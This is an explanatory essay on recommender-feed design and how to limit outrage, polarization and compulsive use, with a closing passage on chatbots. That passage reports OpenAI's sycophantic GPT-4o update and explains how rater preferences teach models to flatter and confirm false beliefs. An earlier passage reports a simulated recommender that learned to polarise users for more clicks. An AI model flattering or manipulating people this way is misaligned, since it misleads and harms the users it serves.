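A filter removes every post whose outrage score is above a cut-off, however much engagement the post would bring. But it removes a post just above the cut-off and doesn't penalise one just below it, even though their scores are almost the same. It also removes posts that the classifier wrongly scores above the cut-off. With the error rates assumed earlier for an outrage classifier, 18 of every 25 posts removed would contain no outrage.

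The designer also has to choose the cut-off. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, choose it with a statistical guarantee, using a method called conformal risk control. Their aim is to limit unwanted videos, meaning those that users flag with a "do not recommend" or "report" button. A model scores each video, and the filter keeps those that score above the cut-off. The researchers try different cut-offs on past data from n users and measure R, the average share of flagged videos among those the filter would have let through to the user. They pick the most permissive cut-off that satisfies:

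(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

α is the largest acceptable share. The added 1 is a safety margin for the case where the next user would flag every video. If α is 2%, R can be at most about 1% with data from 99 users, or about 1.9% with data from 999. The expected share for a new user is then at most α, if new users resemble those in the data.

De Toni and colleagues tested this on records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The share of unwanted videos stayed at or below the target, but strict targets left few videos to show, and a target of zero left none. They filled the gaps with videos the user had already been shown and had not flagged. At first this broke the guarantee, because people sometimes flag a video only the second time it appears. The guarantee held again when they used only videos the user had watched the first time.

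The guarantee covers the average user, so some people may still see far more unwanted videos than average. It also counts only the videos people flag. About 29% of users flagged anything in a month, and over 95% of those users flagged at most one video in a hundred. Watch time can't replace the missing flags, because people watched flagged videos about as fully as they watched other videos.

### Subtracting a penalty

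A penalty lowers a post's score in proportion to its harm, so a mildly angry post loses a little and a furious one loses a lot:

score = engagement − λ × outrage

The penalty weight, λ (lambda), is how much engagement the ranker gives up to avoid one unit of outrage. X's negative weight on reports works the same way, but penalises predicted reports instead of outrage.

Suppose three posts compete for the top of a feed. Post A has a predicted engagement of 10 and an outrage score of 0.9. Post B has 8 and 0.3, and post C has 6 and 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.)

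| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Top post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | A |
| λ = 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | B |
| λ = 12 | −0.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 | C |
| λ = 5, after A's engagement rises to 13 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | A |

A and B tie when 10 − 0.9λ equals 8 − 0.3λ, at λ ≈ 3.33. B and C tie at λ = 10, so B ranks first for any λ between 3.33 and 10. A designer who wanted B on top might choose 5.

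In the last row, A's engagement has risen to 13, perhaps because a new model predicts more replies. A ranks first again, even though the penalty is the same and the posts are no calmer. A fixed penalty therefore limits outrage only while engagement scores stay roughly where they were when the designer set the penalty.

Facebook had a similar problem with a demotion that halved the scores of posts its systems judged to be bad. Merrill and Oremus report that the average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Even after being halved, those scores were high enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

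### Setting a cap

With a cap, the designer fixes the acceptable level of harm instead of its price:

maximise average engagement, with average outrage at most h

If h is 0.3, B is the best choice in the example both before and after A's engagement rises. To get the same result with a penalty after the rise, the designer would have to set λ above 8.33, where A and B now tie, but still below 10.

λ is the rate at which the feed would gain engagement as the cap is loosened. Suppose the feed fills its top slot many times, so it can alternate between posts, and A's engagement is 10 again. Loosening the cap from 0.30 to 0.36 would let A replace B one time in ten. Average engagement would rise from 8 to 8.2, a gain of 3.33 per unit of outrage. Tightening the cap from 0.30 to 0.28 would require C to replace B one time in ten, and average engagement would fall to 7.8, a loss of 10 per unit. B wins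 when λ is between these two rates, 3.33 and 10.

A cap on average outrage can still allow very outrageous posts if calm ones offset them. If A's engagement rises further, to 16, showing A a quarter of the time and C the rest keeps average outrage at exactly 0.3 and gives average engagement of 8.5, which is higher than B's 8. No value of λ then ranks B first. A designer who objects to showing posts like A at any frequency also needs a filter.

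Software can find λ by itself. *LWGR* (2026) describes a recommender that must not perform worse than an earlier model by more than a set amount, and it adjusts λ with a simple rule that would also suit a cap on outrage:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured harm − cap), or zero if that is negative

The table applies the rule to the three posts after A's engagement has risen to 13, with a cap of 0.3 and a step size of 10.

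| Round | λ | Top post | Outrage | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | A | 0.9 | +6 |
| 2 | 11 | C | 0.1 | −2 |
| 3 | 9 | B | 0.3 | 0 |

The penalty rises while the feed is above its cap and falls while it is below. In the second round, the penalty rises too high, and the feed loses more engagement than the cap requires. Smaller adjustments reduce these swings but leave the feed above its cap for longer.

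### Automated Constraint Targeting at YouTube

YouTube uses thresholds of this kind. Wu and colleagues, whose ranker keeps secondary goals above minimum levels, reported that this made the system more stable. The same change to the model's architecture moved one secondary metric by 13.15% when the weights were fixed, but by 1.46% when the software adjusted them to meet the thresholds.

*ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's later method, Automated Constraint Targeting. Each secondary metric has a minimum level and a weight in the ranking formula. The method looks for the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, at which every metric reaches its minimum. Small weights keep the ranking close to what it would be without the minimums, and a metric that already meets its minimum gets a weight of zero.

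In the method's first step, YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidate videos in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests and records how users respond. Ordinary records would be misleading because they cover only videos that the existing ranker promoted.

To estimate what a given set of weights would do, the software then scores both videos in each pair using those weights, treats the higher-scoring one as the winner, and averages the metric over all the winners. Suppose a company wanted at least 90% of the videos people see to be calm. With a weight of 0, calm videos might win 860 of 1,000 pairs. Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 might raise that to 885, 904 and 915. The software would choose 0.2, the smallest of these weights that meets the 90% target.

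With several metrics, the software can search combinations of weights. YouTube instead sets the weights one at a time, which is faster and works if the metrics are largely unrelated. When Chang and colleagues reversed the order for two metrics, the weight they checked came out the same. The software repeats the process regularly, for example daily, and sets separate weights for the live system and each experimental version, so that an A/B test compares versions that are all meant to meet the same thresholds.

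To test the method, the team deliberately changed the ranking model to lower one of the metrics. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with Automated Constraint Targeting. The smaller drop is still nearly three times the 0.8% that routine retraining typically causes. The software therefore keeps the metric close to the threshold but doesn't guarantee that it is met, so somebody still has to watch the live metric.

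The remaining gap is unsurprising because the estimates from pairs are imperfect. Across 100 past A/B tests, they had a correlation of 0.82 with the changes in the live metric, which means they accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the live results.

The paper describes this metric only as "a video property", and a second metric concerns the ranking of different video formats. It doesn't present either as a measure of outrage or addiction. The method could limit outrage if a company had a reliable outrage score for each video. Compulsive use is harder to limit this way, because the method assumes that each metric is an average of something measurable on single videos, such as whether a user liked the video, and a user's loss of control over their viewing can't be measured like that.

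### Rewarding agreement across divides

Bridging changes a feed's ranking to favour content that people on opposing sides both value. Its largest test has been Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to the public only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula that the system uses to predict a rating:

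predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean opposite ways. The software finds the values that best reproduce people's ratings, so people who tend to rate notes alike end up with similar viewpoint numbers. Nobody labels them as left-wing or right-wing. X publishes a note if its helpfulness, the third term, is at least 0.40.

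Suppose 80% of raters lean left (viewpoint +1) and 20% lean right (viewpoint −1). All are equally lenient, ratings run from 0 to 1, and the general average is 0.2.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Average rating | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.3 |
| Note Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

A simple average would rank note P above note Q, because the left-leaning majority rates P very highly. The formula attributes most of those high ratings to P's viewpoint, which it sets at +0.4, leaving a helpfulness of only 0.3. Note Q has no lean and passes with a helpfulness of 0.5.

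The real system is stricter than this example because, when fitting the numbers, it penalises large helpfulness and leniency values five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. If shared politics could explain a note's good ratings, the software therefore tends to attribute them to politics, and the note needs broad support to pass.

*Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the system's original name, checked the results against a survey in which people stated their politics. People across the political spectrum found notes chosen by the bridging formula more helpful than notes chosen by a formula without bridging. This supports the method for notes, which volunteers rate specifically for helpfulness. Likes on a feed are a cruder signal, because people may like a post for its joke or its author.

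*Bridging Systems* (2023) discusses how to apply bridging to feeds and other ways to define it. A ranker could favour posts whose reactions don't split into two opposed camps, or show people more from sources they rarely see. The second method needs no ratings, but it guarantees only that people see posts from the other side, not that they value them. Researchers have since tested bridging in feeds.

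Bridging depends on finding the right divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X's software places each rater and note on a single line to avoid mistaking noise for patterns, and that X expects to add dimensions as it gathers more data. A single line may miss a dispute that cuts across the main one, such as a dispute between people who share the same politics but live in different countries.

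Bridging also targets division more directly than outrage or compulsive use. Left-wing and right-wing users could be equally furious about the passenger dragged off the United Airlines flight, and a bridging ranker could promote their anger because they share it. It could also promote videos that both groups find hard to stop watching. A small group's justified complaint, meanwhile, would rank low if most people outside the group rejected it. A designer who adopts bridging may therefore still need a cap on outrage and some protection for minority complaints.

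### Harm that builds up over weeks

Filters, penalties and caps like those above judge posts by their immediate effects. A habit depends on what came before. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, use a standard model from economics in which past consumption leaves a stock that gradually fades:

stock tomorrow = (1 − δ) × stock today + today's viewing

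Suppose a tenth of the stock fades each day (δ = 0.1), and someone watches videos for an hour a day. The stock climbs towards 10. If trouble starts at 8, this user reaches that level on the sixteenth day, despite watching no more than on the first. No single video caused the problem, so a penalty on individual videos would not have a particular video to target.

Xu and colleagues fitted a model of this type to records from two short-video datasets. They found that earlier viewing in a session increased the appeal of the next video for an average of 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in the other, before fatigue set in. In their simulations, a more varied feed reduced this effect. They call the effect addiction, but a few minutes of growing interest could also mean that the recommendations had come to match what the user enjoyed. The study measured sessions, so it can't show whether a habit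 builds up over weeks.

If such a stock exists, a ranker has to account for how today's choices affect later behaviour. Reinforcement learning can do this because it trains a system to maximise the total reward from a series of decisions. Constrained reinforcement learning also limits the totals of other quantities. For example, a feed might be trained to maximise watch time over a month while keeping the minutes beyond each user's own limit below a set total.

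Planning ahead without such a constraint could make matters worse. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that could plan over a whole session, and it learned to polarise users because that brought more clicks later. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated recommender that didn't plan. It learned only which of four kinds of content users would accept, yet it could still steer them towards addictive behaviour. Simulated users who understood the consequences of their choices mostly avoided this, but many more of them became addicted when the researchers hid the healthy alternative.

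#### The two-stage actor-critic

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built for Kuaishou to maximise total watch time while keeping other responses, such as likes, comments and shares, at or above minimum levels. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses videos and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the user's current state, which helps the actor improve.

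Cai and colleagues found that training one critic on the sum of all the responses, each with its own λ, works badly for rare responses. Every video produces some watch time, but users pressed a "hate" button on only about one video in 2,000, so a critic trained on the sum learns little about what leads users to press it.

The method therefore trains a separate critic for each response. In the first stage, it also trains a separate actor for each secondary response, for example one that tries only to earn likes. In the second stage, it trains the main actor to increase watch time and penalises it for choosing videos very differently from the first-stage actors. The table gives estimates from past data, relative to a system that imitated the app's existing choices.

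| Training method | Watch time | Likes | "Hate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic for the combined reward | +1.70% | +12.57% | +28.1% |
| Separate critics, one stage | +1.14% | +11.04% | −8.49% |
| Two stages | +2.23% | +18.80% | −18.83% |

In the first row, watch time and likes both went up while the system recommended more videos that people hated. Common measures like these can therefore improve while a rare harm gets worse.

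In a live test, the two-stage system increased watch time by 0.379% and shares by 3.376% compared with the app's usual ranker, but comments fell by 0.619%. Its constraints are soft. The team used the same λ for all the secondary responses instead of adjusting λ for each response until it met its minimum, so comments could still fall.

This system can't yet limit compulsive use, because it tries to make people watch for longer and most of its secondary responses are forms of engagement. In the live test, it also planned only until the user left the app. The tests on past data used longer histories, but gave each later response 99% of the weight of the one before. At that rate, a response 1,000 videos ahead counts for less than a ten-thousandth of an immediate one. The average user in the data that De Toni and colleagues studied watched 1,000 videos in about four days. Limiting habits that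 form over weeks would require planning much further ahead and measuring loss of control directly.

A ranking system can account for longer-term effects by simulating them. *Consequential Ranking Algorithms and Long-term Welfare* (2019) proposes generating long sequences of recommendations and user responses, then penalising sequences that end badly for users, as well as large departures from the original ranking. The difficulty then lies in building a simulation that correctly predicts how people change.

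### What control theory proves about bad weights

Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, such as a room with a thermostat. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, apply it to the loop in which recommendations change users and users' reactions change later recommendations. They argue that a one-time correction may not last, because the loop that produced the problem keeps running. Their main concern is fairness, but this argument applies equally to outrage.

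Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, ask which weights make such a loop behave well. In their model, a user's opinion on a topic is a number, with zero as neutral. It moves towards the opinions of the user's contacts, the user's underlying beliefs and the stance of the recommended content. The system chooses recommendations that minimise a total cost over unlimited time. For one user and one topic, if the user would be neutral without the system, the cost at each moment is:

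cost = (p + d)x² + ru² − exu

Here x is the user's opinion and u is the recommended stance. The weight e rewards engagement, which the model equates with agreement between x and u. The weight p penalises extreme opinions, d penalises shifting users' opinions from where they would otherwise be, and r penalises strong recommendations.

For any opinion x, the cheapest recommendation is u = ex/2r, which brings the cost down to (p + d − e²/4r)x². Extreme opinions are therefore costly only if:

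p + d > e²/4r

Suppose p + d is 2 and r is 1. The condition holds when e is 2, because the right-hand side is 1, but fails when e is 3, because the right-hand side is 2.25. When e is 3, an opinion of 1 has a cost of −0.25 and an opinion of 10 has a cost of −25, so the system lowers its cost by making the user more extreme, even though its objective penalises extreme opinions. Because the engagement weight e is squared, doubling it may require the penalties p and d to be four times as large.

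Mariano and Frasca prove a version of this condition for many users and topics, using the largest engagement weight and the smallest penalties. If it holds, the optimal recommendations keep opinions stable. If it fails, the objective no longer ensures stability, though opinions may still settle because contacts and underlying beliefs pull them back.

They construct examples of what can then go wrong. In one, the engagement reward exactly cancels the penalties whenever the recommended stance is a certain multiple (more than double) of the user's own. The cost stays at zero, its lowest possible value, while opinions grow without limit. In another, no optimal policy exists, because for some starting opinions there is always another policy with a slightly lower cost.

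In a longer version, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) adds a penalty for recommending content far from the user's current opinion. This does not necessarily prevent extreme recommendations, because the penalty is zero when the system echoes the user's opinion exactly. When the recommendation u equals the opinion x, the system minimises (p + d + r − e)x². If the weight e is greater than the other three combined, extreme opinions lower this value, however large the new penalty is.

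Another example in the longer version has ten connected users. Their differences on a topic stabilise, but their average opinion drifts without limit. A guardrail metric that tracked only the gap between users would not detect the drift.

The proofs assume that the system knows everyone's opinions and how people influence each other, and that it can recommend a stance of any strength. A real feed must estimate opinions from clicks and can show only existing posts, so this kind of runaway would stop at the most extreme posts available.

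## What happens when a feed is changed to reduce hostility?

Three sets of experiments tested feed changes on real people rather than in mathematical models, then measured how participants felt about their political opponents. Hostility fell in all three, but less so as conditions came closer to everyday use. The drop was roughly 0.25 standard deviations on a test site, 0.1 in people's own X feeds over a week, and 0.03 across three platforms over several months.

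### A test site for political posts

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia and colleagues propose making the health of democracy part of what ranking algorithms optimise for. They take a concept that social scientists already measure in surveys, turn it into instructions for rating posts, and rank posts by the ratings. They call the result a "societal objective function". Theirs ranks each post by its total score on eight attitudes that threaten democracy.

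To test it, they built PolitiFeed, a mock social network showing real political posts from Facebook. In March 2023, they randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to read 60 posts in one of six versions of the feed, or to read nothing. Human experts rated the posts for this first test. Participants then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, which the researchers reversed so that 100 meant the greatest hostility. The table compares each group with people whose feed put the posts with the most likes, comments and shares first.

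| Feed | Difference in hostility (points) |
|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | −5.0 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced with pro-democratic ones | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts blurred behind a warning | −3.2 (could be chance) |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 (could be chance) |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| No feed | −8.1 |

Moving the posts to the bottom reduced hostility by 0.25 standard deviations, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. But a chronological feed did about as well, and people who read nothing were the least hostile. This suggests that a platform could get a similar benefit without rating any posts if it gave up engagement ranking. Jia and colleagues accept that platforms could consider this, but expect them to want to keep control over the order of posts.

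A study that compares 21 pairs of groups will find some differences by chance, and several of the differences in this one only just passed the usual statistical test. But the result held up in a simpler experiment that June with 558 new participants. Average hostility was 74.8 after the engagement feed, 69.0 after a feed that used the human ratings and 69.3 after one that used GPT-4's. In both experiments, the reduction appeared mainly among people with weak party loyalties.

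People spent about as long on the re-ranked feeds as on the engagement feed. This doesn't show whether they would have come back, because the researchers had asked everyone to read 60 posts. The setting also favoured a large effect. Every post was political, whereas Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that politics makes up about 2% of posts on Facebook. Participants also answered the questions immediately after reading for about seven minutes.

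### Ten days on X

A more realistic test has to change the feeds people already use. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, run on X without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for the same eight attitudes. The extension then displayed the posts in a new order.

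Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments in parallel in July and August 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed them. Everyone saw their normal feed for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension changed the feeds of half the participants in each experiment. In one experiment, it moved posts with at least four of the attitudes far down the feed, and these participants saw 91% fewer such posts than the control group. In the other, it inserted extra posts of this kind, and these participants saw 23% more.

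| Effect, on scales from 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate. Two experiments made opposite changes and got opposite results, which makes the finding more persuasive. Participants are also unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X.

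Removing nearly all the hostile posts changed people's warmth by a similar amount to adding about a quarter more. The similarity may be due to chance, since the intervals are wide. It may also be because the added posts came from other participants' feeds and stood out from what the user normally saw.

The results apply to people who see a fair amount of politics. The researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, which ruled out about a quarter of those they screened. They also took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended, so the effect could have faded within a week.

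### Six months on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge addressed the question of duration by using a browser extension to change feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X together from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Budak and colleagues, who reported the results in March 2026, randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five new rankers. Three of the rankers came from a competition among researchers. The organisers added the other two, which use the Perspective API, with some funding from its owner, Jigsaw.

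Participants answered surveys when they signed up, in the week before the November election, and in the week before the January inauguration. The table shows the effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a result that would arise less than 5% of the time if the ranker had no effect.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed reasoning, compassion, curiosity and similar qualities | −0.015 | −0.025 |
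| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and the like | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of each party | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
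| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The second ranker averages a post's scores for six good qualities, then subtracts half its score for manipulative rhetoric and half its score for toxicity. Moral outrage is a small part of the rhetoric score, with a final weight of 1/18, while reasoning has a weight of 1/6. Suppose a post accuses a council of hiding a safety report and scores 0.9 for both reasoning and outrage, with zero for everything else. Its total is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, so it ranks above a bland post with a score of zero. With weights like these, a ranker can demote abuse without hiding well-argued complaints.

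The two Perspective-based rankers only re-sorted the first 50 or so posts that the platform had selected, and they moved a typical post by about 15 places, so the platforms' engagement rankers still influenced what people saw.

#### What changed

Affective polarization fell overall by a statistically significant but tiny amount. A randomly chosen person with a new ranker would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person with the usual feed about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankers had no effect.

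The measure of polarization combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. That change was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

About half of the overall change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 counts only warmth towards the other party. If the 1.5 points divide in the same way as the overall change, Stray and colleagues' longer experiment raised warmth towards the other party by about 0.7 points.

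Only Add News and the ranker that demoted toxic posts had significant effects on their own. But all five estimates point in the same direction, and the experiment was too small to show that any ranker worked better than another.

People's experiences got slightly worse. The surveys asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen content that was bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that extra news about opponents may be dispiriting, and notes that the team had not refined the rankers through user testing. The ranker that demoted toxic posts is the most promising of the five because it reduced polarization without a detectable decline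 in experience.

The feed changes had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of recent news. Even Add News did not improve people's answers to questions about the news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

#### Who and what the experiment missed

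The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual rankings on their phones. More than half of them said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of under nine minutes a day on the three sites. The new rankers probably controlled only a small part of what most participants saw.

Recruiters screened about 250,000 people to find the 9,386 who kept the extension for at least a week, and only 3,739 of those completed the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across the rankers, so dropout is unlikely to have caused the difference between the groups. But those who stayed may respond differently from people who would never install a researcher's software.

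Like other experiments on individuals, this one left the supply of posts as it was, so it can't show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

### Do effects this small matter?

Stray and colleagues expect a platform to achieve more than they did. It could change the feed on phones as well as computers. Users who became less polarized might share less polarizing material, which would also affect their friends. Creators might write more constructively if that brought them a larger audience.

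The argument about phones is strong, since the extension covered so little of people's use. The argument about creators is more speculative, because they might become more constructive or learn to game the score by adding a personal story to an attack.

Stray and colleagues also argue that a ranker's effect lasts. One-off exercises, such as a conversation with an opponent, reduce polarization by 5.4 points on average, but the benefit tends to wear off. A ranker can run every day for as long as the platform keeps it on. The team thinks six months gave users enough time to adjust, so that the measured effect was not just a reaction to something new.

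They go further in their summary, calling the effects of such a change permanent and potentially compounding. The experiment did not show that the effect grows, or test whether people stay less polarized once their old feed returns.

Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5-point drop with about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, at 0.6 points a year. This gives a sense of scale, but a single drop would not stop whatever causes the yearly rise. Without further drops, polarization would be back at its old level in two and a half years.

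Warmer feelings may not lead to other changes. Neither empathy nor support for violence changed in this experiment, and support for undemocratic practices did not change on PolitiFeed. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that political scientists disagree about whether affective polarization weakens democratic norms.

An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would not justify a large sacrifice by users or companies, but it could still be worthwhile across millions of people if it required almost no sacrifice.

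### What does a limit cost a company?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found that people spent less time on two platforms and more on the third. The percentages below are approximate and are based on participants' average daily time on each site.

| Platform | Change in minutes per day | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 | −7% |
| Reddit | −0.20 | −11% |
| X | +0.32 | +11% |
| All three | −0.19 | −2% |

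The team doesn't know why X gained, but thinks the result suggests that platforms haven't found the best trade-off between engagement and social benefit, so some changes could improve both.

Stray and colleagues present these figures as the effect of all five rankers, but they match the results for the two Perspective-based rankers alone to within a thousandth of a minute. A simple average of the five separate estimates puts the gain in time on X at only about 0.13 minutes. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the usual idea of bridging, cut time on X by half a minute a day. The gain on X therefore may not extend to prosocial rankers in general.

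More time on X also doesn't prove that users preferred the new feed. They may have scrolled further because they had trouble finding what they wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts, but their experiment could have missed losses that a company would care about. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, about a sixth less than the control group's 4.96%. This difference could be due to chance or a real loss.

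Political posts in the X experiment drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. This suggests that, if the result holds elsewhere, a company could replace hostile political posts with milder ones and lose little engagement, while showing fewer political posts overall would lose more.

The commercial argument against limits is that a platform that adopts one could lose users to its rivals. If a platform demotes hostile posts and its users come to find it slightly dull, they could move to one without the limit. The first platform would lose the advertising income they bring, and they would see as much hostility as before. On this view, a limit can last only if every large platform adopts it.

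The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an online experiment with 1,000 Americans that gives this argument some support. Researchers showed participants three posts on each of several topics and asked for their views before and after. A personalised engagement ranking, which favoured posts that a participant's own political side had approved, left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking tested, but participants rated its posts as more insightful. A bridging ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics. The researchers suggest that regulation may be necessary, because platforms may resist rankings that threaten their income.

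People's reactions to three posts can't show which platform they would choose over a year. None of the field experiments tested this either. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed all three platforms at once, so its participants could not escape the new ranker by switching from Facebook to X. To test the competitive argument, researchers would have to change one platform, leave its rivals unchanged and see which platforms people used.

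The evidence so far suggests that reducing hostility need not cause engagement to collapse. It doesn't rule out a loss of a few percent, which could be enough to make a company abandon the limit. Companies would also have to pay to rate posts. To lower that cost, Jia and colleagues suggest training a smaller model on a large language model's ratings.

### Is this political steering?

Whoever decides which political posts count as hostile gains influence over what millions of people read. In the X experiment, people felt warmer towards their political opponents when the extension demoted posts rated as hostile, and colder when it promoted them. A platform owner who wanted more division could use the same ratings and software to promote hostile posts.

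Supporters of these rankers reply that existing feeds aren't neutral. An engagement ranker already favours some political posts over others, and X's ranked feed moved users' opinions to the right in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. A platform therefore can't avoid influencing politics by leaving its ranker alone, though any particular replacement could still be unfair.

Piccardi and colleagues detected no difference in effects between Democrats and Republicans, and neither did the PolitiFeed study. But a ranker could affect both groups' feelings equally while demoting far more of one side's posts. One of the eight attitudes is unwillingness to accept facts that favour the other party, such as who lawfully won an election. The definition treats the parties alike, but if one party's politicians dispute more election results in a given year, the ranker will demote more of their supporters'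 posts. A test of fairness would therefore have to examine readers' feelings, which posts were demoted, and whether the software rated equivalent posts from each side alike.

Another defence is that demoting a post is milder than deleting it. Chenyan Jia, who worked on PolitiFeed and the X experiment, told Northeastern University that "censorship concerns" led the team to demote posts in people's X feeds rather than remove them. Participants could still reach those posts by scrolling far enough, but they saw 91% fewer of them, so for most people demotion differed little from removal.

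People object most to interference they can see. On PolitiFeed, participants rated the site about 0.7 standard deviations more threatening to free speech with the warnings than with the engagement feed. Silently moving or replacing the same posts had no such effect. Silent changes are therefore convenient for a platform, but they make the accusation that it is steering users more serious, because people can't object to a political judgement they don't know about. A platform that demotes political posts should at least publish its definitions and the error rates of its ratings.

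The charge also applies more strongly to some rankers than others. Demoting threats and insults mostly requires judging how people argue, though classifiers can still misread dialect or reclaimed slurs. For Add News, the designers had to judge which outlets are reliable and where the political centre lies. They drew half of its posts from moderate sources and a quarter each from the left and the right. Challenging Stereotypes goes further, because it filters out strongly partisan or excessively pessimistic posts. Diverse Approval uses a language model to predict what an average Republican and an average Democrat would value, and its designers did not systematically check those predictions against real people's views.

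Letting users choose their own feed would weaken the objection that a calmer one is imposed on them. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that would let users of Bluesky and related apps select or create their own rankers. But users who enjoy attacks on the other party could keep a feed full of them, so choice alone may help the most hostile users least.

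## How can a limit be built into a chatbot?

A ranker chooses from a list of posts, so an engineer can score every post and demote the worst. A chatbot instead builds each reply a word or part of a word at a time, and even a short reply could take more forms than any classifier could score in advance. A developer can imitate ranking by having the model draft several replies and sending the best one, but this takes several times as much computing and helps only if at least one draft is acceptable. Most limits therefore have to be built into the model's training or the product around it.

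Harm can also build up over weeks even when no single reply looks bad. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. After a month of such answers, the person may still be avoiding the obvious conclusion, yet a classifier that checked each reply separately would have passed them all.

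Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied this kind of drift over six months. They interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight people kept a diary for four weeks. Most began with tasks such as schoolwork or planning and gradually started to confide in the chatbot. One noticed the change only when they wondered why a conversation had been so upsetting. Participants valued having a cheap, non-judgemental listener at any hour. Many carried on despite worrying about dependence, often because they could not find or afford a therapist.

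The researchers think that the chatbots' constant availability, automatic agreement and lack of natural stopping points deepened people's reliance on them. The study was small and looked at people who already used chatbots this way, so it can't show how common the drift into reliance is or what causes it. But it suggests that a limit that simply pushes people away could cut some of them off from their only support.

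### Which signals enter training

The simplest limit is to leave a signal out of training. A developer can choose not to train on thumbs-up ratings, hearts or predictions that a user will keep talking. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' ratings. The company then changed how it used feedback, according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It did not describe the change, but said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, and not only whether people liked an answer at the time.

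Dropping users' ratings doesn't remove the preference for flattery, because paid raters can also prefer it. Anderson and colleagues argue that raters who pick the more pleasing of two answers reward agreement along with kindness, so the model learns to offer both. For example, someone who fears that coworkers are plotting against them may need sympathy without being told that the plot is real, but raters could easily prefer an answer that sympathises and also confirms the plot.

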